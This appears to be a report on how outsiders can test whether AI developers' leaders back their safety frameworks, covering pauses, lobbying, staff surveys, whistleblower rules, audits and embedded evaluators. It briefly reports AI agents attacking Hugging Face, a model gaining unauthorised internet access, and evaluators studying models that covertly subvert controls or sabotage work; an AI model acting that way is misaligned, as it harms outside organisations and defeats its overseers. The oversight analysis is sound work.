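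Anthropic made the clearest sacrifice, though over a different kind of promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* says the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in late February 2026, the same month Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. No incident had forced the refusal, and Anthropic's safety framework did not require it. Its leaders were evidently willing to lose a powerful customer to keep limits on how its model was used, even while loosening a different safety commitment.

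Even that limit was hard to monitor. When interviewers later pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Refusing a contract shows that a leader takes a rule seriously, but applying the rule also requires knowing how customers use the system.

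### What a pause after a breach reveals

Leaders might pause after a breach to prevent another attack because they are committed to safety, or because a second attack could bring the company lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. A leader can have both motives at once.

Some invented rates illustrate how much this weakens the evidence. An observer again starts with a 50 percent belief that a company's leaders are committed. If 90 percent of committed leaders and 70 percent of uncommitted leaders would pause after a public attack by their own agents, seeing the pause raises that belief only to 56 percent (0.90 / 1.60). If 40 percent of committed leaders and 5 percent of uncommitted leaders would stop a profitable project because of a test result that no outsider knows about, seeing them stop it raises the belief from 50 to 89 percent (0.40 / 0.45).

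| Act in 2026 | What prompted it | Did the safety framework require it? | Evidence of leadership backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | A public attack and a possible Critical rating | Partly | Weak to moderate |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's unauthorised internet access | Unclear | Weak to moderate |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | Unclear | Moderate |
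| Anthropic's August measures | Breaches of three organisations | No | Weak to moderate |
| Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms | A customer's demand | No | Strong on military use, indirect on its safety framework |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, by its own account | Unknown | Weak without dates |

Decisions made before a breach became public help separate the motives. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after the server crash in early July, when it could easily have kept them on hold and no journalist or regulator was watching. If senior leaders knew about the crash, that choice is better evidence of their priorities than the August pause. If they didn't know, the company had a reporting failure, which is a different problem. Later conduct also helps. If OpenAI keeps its expensive new monitoring for two years without public pressure, that will be good evidence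 of leadership backing.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay will provide little evidence of whether its leaders back them until it declares a highly capable model. Its public offering in November has probably made them harder to keep. SAN predicts that analysts may judge Anthropic "too safe" if a competitor releases a stronger model first. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic rules out slowing down alone and claims that it will lose to competitors unless its models help build the next ones.

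The prospectus also warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The 2023 policy would have called for a pause in that situation, but the prospectus lists it as a risk to the business. Companies disclose even remote risks in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence of a plan. Still, investors can no longer point to a firm promise about what Anthropic would do.

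### Positions on regulation

Leaders who say they cannot slow down alone can support laws that bind their competitors too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators' help. Their companies' positions on actual bills are therefore a reasonable test of how much they want that help.

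California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols and to hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, three months after signing the Seoul commitments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that the federal government should regulate frontier AI safety. Wiener answered that the bill only required large developers to do what they had already promised. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic criticised an early draft and obtained amendments. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

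SB 53, a narrower California bill that became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. In August, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU Code of Practice or an agreement with the federal government's AI testing centre. This would have spared OpenAI some duplicate work but left California enforcing less of its own law.

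Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores when he ran for Congress. Bores, who wanted to make safety frameworks compulsory, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Brockman donated his own money, so the donations reflect a senior leader's personal conduct rather than company policy.

Companies can reasonably prefer federal law, since they could otherwise face fifty sets of rules, but this position is less convincing when Congress is not close to passing anything. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction" at the federal level. That July, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Evaluators can check whether it now supports a specific bill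 with penalties, and what amendments its lobbyists request in private. Anthropic has the most consistent record of the three, though Williams and Freund think it has done too little given its own argument that only collective action will work.

A leader's support for a safety bill is imperfect evidence of their commitment to safety. Elon Musk publicly backed SB 1047, but the Future of Life Institute later gave his company xAI a failing grade for safety.

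## What employees see and can report

Outsiders usually hear about a difficult safety decision only after the company announces it, but employees may have watched it happen. They might know which manager cut a test from ten days to four, or that an adviser withdrew an objection after a phone call. None of this has to appear in minutes or organisation charts, and a leader who wants to look committed has good reason to keep it out.

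Few engineers see the chief executive make decisions, so they judge leaders' priorities largely from what their own managers reward and punish. Many also own valuable shares in the company.

### Safety-climate surveys

Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much management values safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the term in 1980. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) adds that the perception concerns how safety management works in practice at a particular moment. Researchers usually measure it by asking employees how strongly they agree with a list of statements, then averaging the answers across a work group.

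Statements about management commitment typically ask whether senior managers act quickly when somebody reports a hazard, and whether they still insist on safe working when production falls behind. A version for an AI developer might include:

- "Senior leaders would delay a release if our safety tests were unfinished."
- "Leaders follow the safety framework even when a competitor is about to launch."
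- "People who raise safety concerns here do not damage their careers."

The case for such surveys comes mainly from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, covered workers in industries from mining to health care and found that, of the influences they compared, a group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, looked at separate parts of safety climate and found that perceived management commitment was the most robust predictor of injuries.

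Safety climate has a modest association with injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke, which found a correlation of −0.33 in studies that measured climate first and counted injuries afterwards. Differences in climate therefore accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in injuries (0.33 squared). This makes climate a useful warning sign but a poor basis for judging a single company.

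The direction of causation is also unclear, because poor leadership can lead to injuries, but an injury can also persuade employees that their leaders are careless. Clarke found a weaker correlation, −0.22, in studies that counted injuries from before the survey. But when Beus and colleagues separated a group's shared climate from individuals' opinions, they found that a group's past injuries predicted its climate better than its climate predicted future injuries. Many of the studies that Christian and colleagues pooled measured both at once, often from the same people's answers, so they cannot show which is the cause.

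The same problem would arise at an AI developer. If a surveyor had questioned OpenAI's staff in August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the staff would probably have rated their leaders lower than they would have in June, even if the leaders had not changed. A series of surveys that began before the incident would help separate the effect of the incident from any change in the leaders.

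Nobody can check an AI developer's safety climate score against a count of catastrophes, the way researchers check scores in other workplaces against injury counts. Even injury counts are unreliable, because frightened employees report fewer injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported. A survey is therefore better evidence of how staff think their leaders treat safety than of how safe the company's models are.

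### The panel that examined Boeing

Aviation offers the strongest precedent for asking staff about their leaders. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety management in 2020. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the panel included experts from NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), unions, other manufacturers and Boeing. It began work in March 2023 and reported its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

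On paper, Boeing had responded thoroughly to the crashes. Its board created a permanent safety committee and gave itself a way to take back bonuses from executives whose misconduct or negligent supervision compromised safety. The company opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up and appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. Boeing declared in its policy that "we make safety our top priority", although product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of the 2022 annual incentive award.

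The panel compared these arrangements with what employees knew and experienced. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to senior executives and a board member.

The panel observed a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other staff on safety culture. It found no objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched the company's description. Many employees knew little about the safety-culture programme, and people across the company doubted that the new safety management system would last.

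Some of these failures would have been nearly impossible to find in documents. Boeing employs engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, and it had given them new supervisors outside the design organisation to protect their independence. The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But some engineers said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

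Speak Up had similar problems. Employees distrusted its anonymity and preferred to take concerns to their managers, who did not consistently enter them into the company's safety system. A manager who decided an employee's pay might also have to investigate that employee's report. Employees who filed reports often never learned the outcome.

Boeing had some influence over the evidence because it arranged the interview logistics, and some interviewees mentioned a briefing from its lawyers beforehand. This is more likely to have discouraged criticism than encouraged it, which makes the criticism that emerged more credible. A bigger weakness is that the panel used mainly qualitative methods and wrote of "many" employees or "a majority", so readers can't be sure how widespread the disconnect was. The crashes may also have lowered employees' opinion of their leaders, but they don't explain why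 an engineer was still reporting to the wrong supervisor.

The panel made 53 recommendations, including regular safety-culture surveys and assessments by outside organisations. Fortune (2024) reported that Boeing was preparing a 90-day plan, due on 28 May, to overhaul its quality and safety practices.

### Reporting rights in the EU and California

Measure 8.3 of the EU Code of Practice commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of evidence for one, including the staff incentives discussed earlier. The other six describe a company where leaders explain the safety framework clearly to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about risk. In such a company, anonymous surveys find that employees are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework. Employees use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they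 report. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year. It does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person reasonably believes the information is true.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists anonymous staff surveys and active use of internal reporting channels among its examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture. The examples are joined by "and/or", so a signatory could skip the survey. The number of reports is also ambiguous, because if 4,000 employees file none in a year, they may have nothing to report or may be afraid to report. An outsider would learn more from what the company did about the reports it received. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter thought that existing European law left gaps in protection for whistleblowers, and they urged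 the AI Office to open its own reporting channel with anonymous communication.

California's SB 53 makes some of these protections compulsory. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the law protects covered employees from retaliation if they tell the authorities that a developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Illinois's SB 315 closely matches these provisions.

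SB 53 also requires the company to share these reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except those accused in them. This matters for judging leadership backing because a chief executive who has received a report cannot later claim not to have known about it.

The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who happens to see a colleague skip a test may not be covered. Reports of weak leadership backing may not be protected either, because an executive who keeps refusing a safety team's requests for compute may be breaking no law and creating no specific danger that an employee could point to.

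### The labs' policies and records

The Future of Life Institute scored nine developers' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. It used public documents and the companies' survey answers. It gave no points where it found no information, so a low score can reflect secrecy as well as a bad policy. The table shows its results for five of the companies.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
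|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The three leading companies have nearly equal total scores but differ on measures that matter for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI and Google received full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, while Anthropic and Meta received none. Of the five companies, only Anthropic scored points for letting investigators and anonymous reporters write to each other, which helps because first reports often omit information the investigator needs. No company earned points for monitoring for retaliation during the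 year after an investigation.

Meta told the institute that it was developing a channel for reporting AI risks, including breaches of its safety framework. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Unless the final version makes an exception, the Chief AI Officer would receive any complaints about their own conduct.

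How companies have treated past critics is evidence of their leaders' commitment to safety. In its exit terms, OpenAI once threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares, which they had already earned, if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company). When the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI withdrew them and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The threat could still have kept people quiet, so former employees' earlier silence was weak evidence that they approved of OpenAI's leaders.

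Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, who signed it when she left and later wrote a critical memoir. The Future of Life Institute reports that an emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and that she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The case did not concern Meta's AI safety framework, but it shows the company's AI researchers the penalties they might face for criticizing it. The institute also found no statement from Meta that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. On that item, it gave Anthropic and Google nine points out of ten and OpenAI seven.

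Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, and the institute knew of no whistleblower or retaliation incident there since mid-2025. Individual dismissals are harder to interpret. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind claims that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, and Google disputes his account. Until a tribunal hears the evidence, such a case is a reason to ask how the company treats dissent, but it doesn't prove that the company punishes dissenters.

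### Resignations and open letters

People who leave in protest can speak more freely than those who stay, but they are not a representative sample. Suppose ten employees of a 1,000-person company resign and criticise its leaders. An outsider could not tell from the number of resignations whether the company had only 40 unhappy employees, of whom these ten were the most outspoken, or 600, most of whom stayed quiet to keep their salaries and shares.

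Surveys of current staff have the opposite bias, since they miss people who left because of the problem. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of construction workers in Ethiopia, acknowledges that it did not include absent workers, some of whom might have left because of an injury. Similarly, if an AI developer drives out its critics, its survey results could improve.

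An outsider should ask what each employee could see. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. He had run a safety team and dealt with those leaders directly, and other sources later supported his complaint that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. His account is good evidence about leadership backing, though he was a party to the dispute.

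Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, and giving up shares suggests that he was sincere. But his warning was about the technology, and a person can hold that fear while working for leaders who fund safety properly and follow their own framework. He would reveal more about Anthropic's leaders by describing a particular decision they had made.

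Open letters bring in more people, but signing is voluntary, so they have the same selection problem. In June 2024 the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms led to the "Right to Warn" campaign for stronger whistleblower protection. Its complaint was about how companies treat employees who speak up, which bears directly on their leaders. A letter about the industry's speed, such as "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), is less direct evidence about any one company. A reader needs to know how many signatories worked at each developer when they signed, how many colleagues could have signed, and whether their own leaders had already endorsed the message, in which case signing took little courage.

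Staff letters can also support leaders, as in 2023, when OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return. Some may have signed because they could see which colleagues already had.

### When half the staff do not answer

A survey that invites every employee avoids some of these problems, but some people may not respond. Suppose that 500 of a company's 1,000 employees respond and 400 of them, or 80 percent, say that leaders back safety. The true share among all employees could be anywhere from 40 percent, if all the nonrespondents disagree, to 90 percent, if they all agree. The company could announce "80 percent" without lying even if most of its staff disagreed.

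If a share *r* of staff respond and a share *p* of respondents are favourable, the favourable share of all staff lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). In the table, *p* is 80 percent throughout.

| Staff who respond | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 90% |
| 70% | 56% | 86% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% |

The Future of Life Institute's notes on best practice call for an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute's records on companies cite no such survey. If 80 percent of responses were favourable, at least 87.5 percent of a company's staff would have to respond to make it certain that the company met the standard.

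Researchers often set a lower minimum response rate. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, which used surveys of US fire departments, repeated some of its calculations without departments where fewer than 60 percent of firefighters responded. This is a sensible way to check whether those departments distort the results, but it doesn't show what the firefighters who didn't respond thought.

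It would be more useful for the surveyor to choose 50 of the 500 non-respondents at random and persist until all of them have answered in confidence. If 25 are favourable, the best estimate for the whole company falls from 80 to 65 percent. Allowing for the small sample, the true figure probably lies between 58 and 72 percent, a narrower range than 40 to 90. The calculation still assumes that people answer honestly.

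### A survey that leaders cannot steer

Boeing's panel wanted the company's leaders to lead its surveys and receive the results promptly. That makes sense when the aim is to fix problems, because staff are more likely to respond if leaders encourage them, and leaders have to make the changes. But leaders should not control the questions, timing or raw answers of a survey meant to judge them. The board's safety committee or a regulator could hire the surveyor, who should have no other business with the company to lose.

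The surveyor should invite all employees, contractors, and people who left in the past year. The company should first release them in writing from any agreement that might stop them from answering. Repeating the same questions every six months, on dates the surveyor chooses, would make it harder for leaders to time the survey to their advantage and easier to see the effect of a recent incident.

In employee surveys, questions about events are better than questions about attitudes. Employees may agree that "our leaders care about safety" out of loyalty. They would find it harder to answer out of loyalty if asked, "In the past six months, did anyone shorten a safety test you worked on to meet a launch date?" The surveyor can also compare their answers with the test logs.

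A company-wide average can hide the views of the people who know most. If 90 percent of 960 ordinary employees are favourable but only 10 of the 40 safety staff are, the overall figure is still 87 percent. The surveyor should therefore report results separately for executives, safety staff and everyone else, but merge any group so small that managers could guess who said what. A large difference between executives and safety staff would indicate a disconnect like the one at Boeing.

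Employees who own shares have a reason to give flattering survey answers if they expect the results to become public, and Anthropic's stock market listing may have strengthened that reason. Giving the detailed results only to the board and a regulator would reduce the temptation, though the public would learn less. Managers and lawyers may still coach staff, as Boeing's lawyers may have done in their briefing. The surveyor can ask employees whether anyone discussed with them how to answer, and report how many said yes alongside the results.

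## Internal audits and outside compliance reviews

An employee survey can show that many staff think their leaders cut safety tests short, but someone has to check the company's records to find out whether they are right. Internal audits and outside compliance reviews both do this. Internal auditors work for the company and test its controls, but they report to the board rather than to the managers they test. In an outside compliance review, another organisation checks whether the company followed its own safety framework.

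### How the two checks work

| Stage | Internal audit | Outside compliance review |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A plan based on the company's main risks, which the board approves | The safety framework, or parts of it, over a set period |
| Criteria | Laws, professional standards and company policies | The framework's commitments, ideally rewritten as testable rules |
| Access | Unrestricted in principle | Whatever the company agrees to |
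| Evidence | Files, logs, interviews and repeated tests throughout the year | The same kinds of evidence, usually over weeks or months |
| Findings | Controls that failed, why, and how serious the failure was | For each commitment, whether the company complied or the reviewer could not tell |
| Report | Goes to the board and is rarely public | Goes to the company, which may publish all, some or none of it |
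| Follow-up | Auditors return to check that managers fixed the problem | Only if the company agreed to it beforehand |

Suppose a framework requires the chief executive to read the safety advisers' recommendation before approving a release. The auditor obtains the recommendation and the approval and checks their dates against the computer system's records. If the approval came first, the auditor reports an exception and looks for the cause. The advisers may have been late, or the chief executive may not have waited for them. Managers then propose a remedy, and the auditor examines later releases to see whether it worked, since a company could otherwise agree to every audit recommendation without changing anything.

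### Internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides internal audits into three levels. Model-level audits check, for example, whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid. System-level audits cover security, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits cover decision rights, board oversight, how staff escalate concerns, and the use of overrides, so most of the evidence about leadership backing falls under this level.

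Governance audits are also the cheapest and least disruptive of the three kinds in the comparison, and their findings last longest because governance structures change infrequently. The findings may not last as long at AI developers. In 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research leadership, added new reviews before internal use and release, and began rewriting its framework, so an audit from that January would have become outdated within the year.

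Audits can be annual, quarterly, prompted by events or continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company audited annually could release three between audits. They recommend different frequencies for different subjects. For leadership backing, it would make sense to audit the formal structure once a year and the decisions behind each major release soon after it.

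A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do the whole audit, or have an internal chief audit executive direct outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the third arrangement because the company can restrict its most sensitive material to employees while the outside specialists add expertise and credibility.

The main difficulty is independence, because internal auditors test the people who run the company that employs them. Reporting to the board protects them only if the directors control the auditors' pay and dismissal, and even that may not be enough at a founder-led company. Anthropic's president chairs its board, for example, so an auditor there would need to report to a committee without executives.

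Outsiders seldom see internal audit reports, but they can ask whether a developer has an internal audit function, whether directors receive its reports unedited, and how many of its findings managers have left unresolved past the deadline. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that, when developers obtained assurance, it covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

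### Outside compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues set out six choices a company must make about a compliance review: who conducts it, what information they use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, whether a failure delays anything, and when reviews happen. For each, they describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option.

A minimalist compliance review uses only structural information, such as organisation charts and published policies. This information shows how the company intends to govern itself, so the review could not detect a chief executive who ignores the safety advisers. Testing leadership backing would require at least the more ambitious version, which adds internal reports and staff interviews. The comprehensive version also covers operational records and technical systems.

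Large accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews but have little expertise in frontier AI, while evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research understand frontier AI but have little expertise in compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing them. Accountants can handle more of a leadership review than of a technical one, because they don't need to understand machine learning to see that a decision was approved before the advice on it was given. Law firms are skilled interviewers and can often protect their findings under attorney-client privilege. Such protection is attractive to the company, but it could prevent anyone else from seeing the findings.

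The reviewer also has to turn vague commitments into testable criteria. Almost any budget could satisfy a promise of "sufficient resources", so the reviewer could instead check that every required evaluation has a named lead and at least 20 business days.

A company that agrees to delay a release if the review finds serious failures gives up some control over its launch dates. That agreement is modest evidence that senior leaders back the company's safety commitments, and the evidence becomes stronger if the company ever has to honour the agreement and does. Under the minimalist option, a failed review does not delay the release.

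Reviews may also improve conduct. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. But a company that behaves better because it expects a review is harder to judge. The reviewer should therefore look mainly at decisions leaders made before they knew anyone would check them.

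### An audit programme for leadership backing

A reviewer could test leadership backing against six criteria. For each one, the reviewer needs to define what record would satisfy it and write separate questions for executives and for the people under them.

| Criterion | Record that would satisfy it | Question for executives | Question for subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named executive considered the safety advice before each release | Recommendation and approval, with system dates in that order | What in the advice made you hesitate? | Could your advice still have changed the launch? |
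| No decision skipped a required review | A complete list of decisions, each with its review | Which reviews did you waive, and why? | Which models did you never get to review? |
| Safety teams received what leaders promised | Payroll, computing logs and test dates | Which request did you last refuse? | What have you stopped asking for? |
| Directors saw the advisers' objections | The advisers' original text in the board papers | Who edited the board's summary? | Did the board see what you wrote? |
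| Leaders repaired known failures | A list of failures with owners, deadlines and proof of repair | Which repairs are overdue? | Which repairs exist only on paper? |
| Leaders followed the framework when it was costly | Launch plans from before and after a bad test result, with reasons for any override | What did the framework cost you this year? | When did the launch date take priority? |

The reviewer should read the records first, then interview the subordinates, and interview the executives last in order to ask them about particular events. The reviewer should choose the interviewees and meet them without managers or company lawyers present. Interviewing several people about each event, including some who had no complaint, makes it harder for an executive to guess who had spoken.

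The reviewer should next investigate the points on which the two groups disagree. A head of research might say that she reads every recommendation in full, while two evaluators say that she sees only a summary. The document system may show whether she opened the full text. If it doesn't, the reviewer should report both accounts and leave the point unresolved.

Each criterion then receives one of five grades:

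- Met: the rule exists, and every record that the reviewer checked complies with it.
- Partly met: there were exceptions, but leaders found and corrected them before the review.
- Not met: there were exceptions that leaders did not explain, or knew about and tolerated.
- Access refused: the company withheld the records or interviews that the test needed.
- No occasion: the situation did not arise during the period.

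The last two grades keep missing evidence from being counted as success. A company that never had a bad test result should get "no occasion" for the sixth criterion, however well it does on the others. The reviewer should publish the grades separately, because in an average, a high grade for funding could hide an unexplained override.

### Choosing which decisions to check

Reviewers rarely have time to read every file, so they take a sample. Suppose a company made 40 decisions that required a safety review, and its leaders bypassed the review in four of them. A reviewer picks ten at random. The first file is compliant with probability 36/40, the second with probability 35/39, and so on down to 27/31 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives a 30 percent chance that the sample misses all four bypassed decisions, and so a 70 percent chance of finding at least one. With a sample of 20, the chance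 of finding at least one rises to 95 percent.

If leaders bypassed *K* of *N* decisions and the reviewer samples *n* of the *N*, the chance of finding at least one bypassed decision is 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

| Bypassed decisions among 40 | Chance of finding one with a random 10 | Chance of finding one with a random 20 |
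|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 92% | more than 99% |

Sampling is good at detecting repeated lapses but can easily miss an isolated one. The most important override of the year may be isolated, so the reviewer should also read the file of every model that came close to a risk threshold.

These probabilities hold only if the reviewer picks the files at random. If the company chooses them, it can hand over 36 of the 40 files without revealing any of the four bypassed decisions.

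The list of 40 also has to be complete. Leaders who skip a review may never enter the decision in the register, so the reviewer should build a second list from deployment logs and launch announcements. Any release that appears only on the second list needs an explanation. Backdated paperwork can also hide bypassed decisions. If the reviewer recognises a bypassed decision only half the time, the chance of finding one in a sample of ten falls from 70 to 42 percent.

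### Reviews of Anthropic and G42

According to Homewood and colleagues, Anthropic and G42, the Emirati technology company, had both committed by May 2025 to commissioning compliance reviews. Anthropic's was to take place roughly once a year and check whether the company had followed the procedures its policy required. Anyone relying on either commitment should ask for the reviewer's name, the period and policy version the review covered, and the reviewer's own conclusion, since a company's statement that a review took place provides none of these.

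METR has reviewed several of the published risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. These reviews are a different kind of outside work on Anthropic, and the kind that readers can examine in most detail. For a pilot in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR read that report unredacted and also assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the reasons for them.

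In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample and framing. So a reviewer that had worked with Anthropic for months was willing to criticise it in public. But these reviews assess the company's case about risk. They do not show whether executives waited for the safety advice or obeyed their own rules, which a procedural review would test.

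### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they are needed because tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and because many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as well as on the model. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

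Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Excluding privileged material matters most for judging leaders, because executives tend to consult lawyers about their riskiest decisions.

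Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that, outside the excluded categories, Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. These are good conditions for the separate interviews that a leadership audit needs.

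METR published its first embedded assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. The assessment was about how much faster Anthropic's research had become, not how its leaders make decisions. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

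In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out uncertainty that readers would have wanted to know about. Auditors assessing leadership would ask who approved the shorter wording and whether that person had read the longer version.

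### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. The table compares their work with that of Anthropic's evaluators, who include the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions, which METR may criticise |
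| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays it and is also its business partner |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' controls | Needs confirmation before publishing what staff say |
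| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Access only to material and staff that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Both were much longer than the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which the researchers had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that those researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident.

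The rules about talking to staff are the main weakness for anyone assessing OpenAI's leaders. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee therefore could not report to Apollo that an executive overruled the safety team without OpenAI knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might contain objections that never reached a formal document.

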